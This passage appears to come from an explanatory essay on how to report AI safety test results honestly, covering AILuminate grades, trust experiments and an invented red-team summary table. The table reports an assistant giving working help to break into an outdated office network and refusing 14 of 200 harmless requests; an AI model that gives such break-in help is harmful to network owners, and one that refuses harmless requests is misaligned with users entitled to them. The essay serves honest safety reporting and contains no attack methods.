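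A system's grade can also change even though the system stays the same. If the reference fails on 4% of requests, a system that fails on 3% is graded Good. If a better reference then fails on only 1.5%, the same system fails twice as often as the reference and drops to Fair. MLCommons intends the standard to rise this way, which gives developers a reason to improve. But a buyer who sees the grade fall could easily think the product has become more dangerous.

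The grade bands are wide, too. With a reference rate of 4%, systems that fail on 2.1% and 5.9% of requests are both graded Good, while one that fails on 1.9% is graded Very Good. The benchmark's automatic grader is designed to err towards calling answers unsafe, and a result's margin of error can span several grades. The reference system's score has the same bias, which cancels some of the error. The formula doesn't include how often a system refuses safe requests, so a system that refused every request would presumably be graded Excellent.

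The case for simple grades is still strong. Peter Mattson of MLCommons told AIwire that the aim was something that "a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with". *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that supports the idea that one imperfect figure can help. Its 330 participants made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%.

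Some participants saw an accuracy score for each system. The score was incomplete, because a third of the bad systems also had high scores, but it helped people avoid bad systems and earn more. The benefit shrank when nine of the ten systems were bad. In that hardest setting, Erlei and colleagues gave another 30 people complete information. They avoided the bad systems, but delegated only about 58% of their decisions and earned roughly 20% less than they could have. Complete information was therefore not enough to make people decide well, although the experiment doesn't show that they would do better with less.

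AILuminate could keep its grades and print the counts next to them: "Good: 30 violating answers per 1,000 requests, compared with 40 for the reference system." The extra line would prevent most of the misunderstandings above. MLCommons' example of how developers can publicise a result already includes the system's version, the language, the benchmark version and the date of retrieval.

### A one-page summary of the 200-goal test

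The summary below applies this evidence to the earlier example, in which testers made five attempts at each of 200 goals. The product, the harmless requests and the details of the testing are invented.

| Safety test of Example Assistant, version 4.2 | |
|---|---|
| What did the testers do? | They tried to get harmful help with 200 goals involving fraud or computer crime. They had five tries at each goal, in English, with an ordinary customer account. |
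| How often did they succeed? | They reached 9 of the 200 goals within five tries. This does not mean that 9 in 200 users get harmful help, because most people never ask for it. |
| How certain is that number? | For goals like these, the true figure is probably between 5 and 17 in 200. It could be almost twice as high as in this test. |
| How often did the assistant refuse harmless requests? | It refused 14 of 200 harmless requests on the same subjects. The true figure is probably between 8 and 23 in 200. |
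| What was the worst result? | The assistant gave correct help with breaking into an outdated office network. A person with basic computer skills could have used it, but free tools already offer similar help. |
| What did nobody test? | Other languages, web browsing, teenage users, weapons, self-harm, and attackers who try more than five times. |
| Who ran the test? | Two security specialists from an outside company, which the developer paid. A third specialist checked the answers. |
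| When does this result expire? | On 1 March 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the model or its filters. The test took place in November 2026. |

Both main results are out of 200, so readers can compare them directly. The testers would have to plan for this by choosing equal numbers of harmful goals and harmless requests. A trivial bypass and a disastrous one each add one to the count, so a separate row describes the worst result. That row gives the severity in words because most readers wouldn't know what a level such as "CJS-1" means.

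The rows on certainty describe a 95% confidence interval as the range that probably contains the true figure. This simplification seems acceptable on a page for the public if there is a link to the full calculation.

As in the Lunesta box, a second column would help readers judge whether 9 of 200 is a lot. It could show results for the assistant's previous version or a rival product, if the testers had pursued the same goals in the same way.

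### "98.8% safe"

A marketing department could describe the same test like this: "Example Assistant is 98.8% safe. Independent experts launched 1,000 attacks, and harmful answers were extremely rare." Nearly every phrase in this description is misleading, although the arithmetic is correct, since 988 of the 1,000 attempts failed.

| Phrase | Fault |
|---|---|
| "98.8%" | It counts single attempts. People who could try five times reached 4.5% of the goals, which is almost four times the 1.2% that this figure implies. |
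| "safe" | The test covered two kinds of harm in one language. Readers may think the figure covers everything the assistant does. |
| "Independent experts" | The developer paid them, which readers would want to know. |
| "1,000 attacks" | The testers pursued 200 goals, so the number exaggerates the variety of the test. |
| "extremely rare" | Readers will disagree widely about what this means, and a count was available. |

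What the statement omits is as misleading as its wording. It gives no range, date or product version, and it doesn't mention the 14 harmless requests that the assistant refused. It also leaves out the break-in help, so readers might assume that the harmful answers were merely rude. People may treat missing information as moderately good news, so they are unlikely to be cautious enough about these omissions.

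A developer could cheaply test whether the longer summary works better by showing each version to a random group of readers. It could then ask them how many goals the testers reached, whether the testers might have reached more with more tries, and whether anyone had tested the assistant in Spanish. With 200 readers in each group, the experiment would usually detect a rise from 60% to 75% in correct answers. A third group could read the table's content as ordinary paragraphs, which would avoid the weakness in many of the fact-box trials.

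### Replacing three common claims

Developers often summarise tests in a few words. The replacements below are longer, but each would still fit in a press release. The numbers in them are invented.

| Claim | Replacement |
|---|---|
| "Blocked all attacks" | "In November 2026, testers made 300 separate attempts with publicly known methods, and none worked. The true rate for attempts like these could still be as high as 1 in 100, and a new method might work far more often." |
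| "Twice as safe" | "Testers reached 18 of 200 goals with the old version and 9 of the same 200 with the new one. The old version refused 10 of 200 harmless requests, and the new one refuses 14." |
| "No bypass found" | "Six specialists searched for a total of 300 hours and found no way past the safeguards. Someone with more time or skill might find one." |

The claim "blocked all attacks" leaves out that the testers tried only published methods. "Twice as safe" could mean that attackers achieved 9 of 200 goals instead of 18, or 1 of 10,000 instead of 2, and the first is a far larger improvement. It also treats safety as one quantity, which hides the extra false refusals. "No bypass found" is the most accurate of the three, but a reader cannot tell whether the testers searched for an afternoon or a year.

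### Do caveats bury the message?

Communications staff will object that nobody remembers a page of qualifications, and that admitting doubt makes a company look incompetent. Scientists and officials have long shared the second worry. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested that worry in four experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

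In the first experiment, people read a short text containing one number, such as an estimate that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. One group saw only the estimate, another also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third read that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows the combined effects across all four experiments, in standard deviations, compared with stating no uncertainty.

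| | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Statement in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The numerical range reduced trust in the number slightly and trust in the people behind it hardly at all, while the vague statement of uncertainty reduced trust considerably more. On the BBC website, readers who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" noticed the uncertainty but did not trust the number or the statisticians significantly less. People's existing attitudes did not change how they reacted to the uncertainty, even with migration figures, a contested subject. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 participants, which likewise found that a range may slightly reduce trust in the number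 but doesn't affect trust in its source.

Nine bypasses in 200 goals is an imprecise result, so a reader who trusts it a little less after seeing the range has understood it better.

Adding only the word "estimated" did not make people see a number as more uncertain, so it is useless as a warning. Halving or doubling the width of the range also made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was, probably because they had nothing to compare the range with. The summary therefore adds that the true figure could be almost twice as high.

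Reporting a range can also reduce some readers' trust. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier studies in which 25% to 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In small focus groups on breast cancer screening, a confidence interval on a graph confused women with less education and reduced their trust. Most of this research concerns government or medical figures. Readers may be more suspicious of a company that reports on its own product, and nobody seems to have tested whether a range increases or reduces that suspicion.

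Overconfidence can also damage trust. In eight interviews by Warren and colleagues, people found low confidence in a correct answer confusing but acceptable. They considered high confidence in a wrong answer a serious failure, and one said he would probably stop using AI. The sample is small, but a company that advertises "98.8% safe" risks the same reaction when the first bypass reaches the news.

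The objection is stronger when it comes to length. Bogucka and colleagues cite a test of AI model cards in which non-experts found the longer versions harder to understand, although the short version slightly reduced trust in the AI. Technical terms can also put readers off. One person interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labels, thought people with no knowledge of machine learning would probably not understand the labels' technical measures.

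A sensible approach is to publish results in layers. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) does this with a plain-language "AI Nutrition Label" for newcomers, a second level for comparing models and a third with the definitions and individual judgements. A safeguard report could begin with the one-page summary and link to the coverage table, the grading rules and the intervals. If there is room for only one sentence, it should give the two counts and the conditions readers most need: "In November 2026, testers reached 9 of 200 harmful goals within five tries, and the assistant refused 14 of 200 harmless requests."
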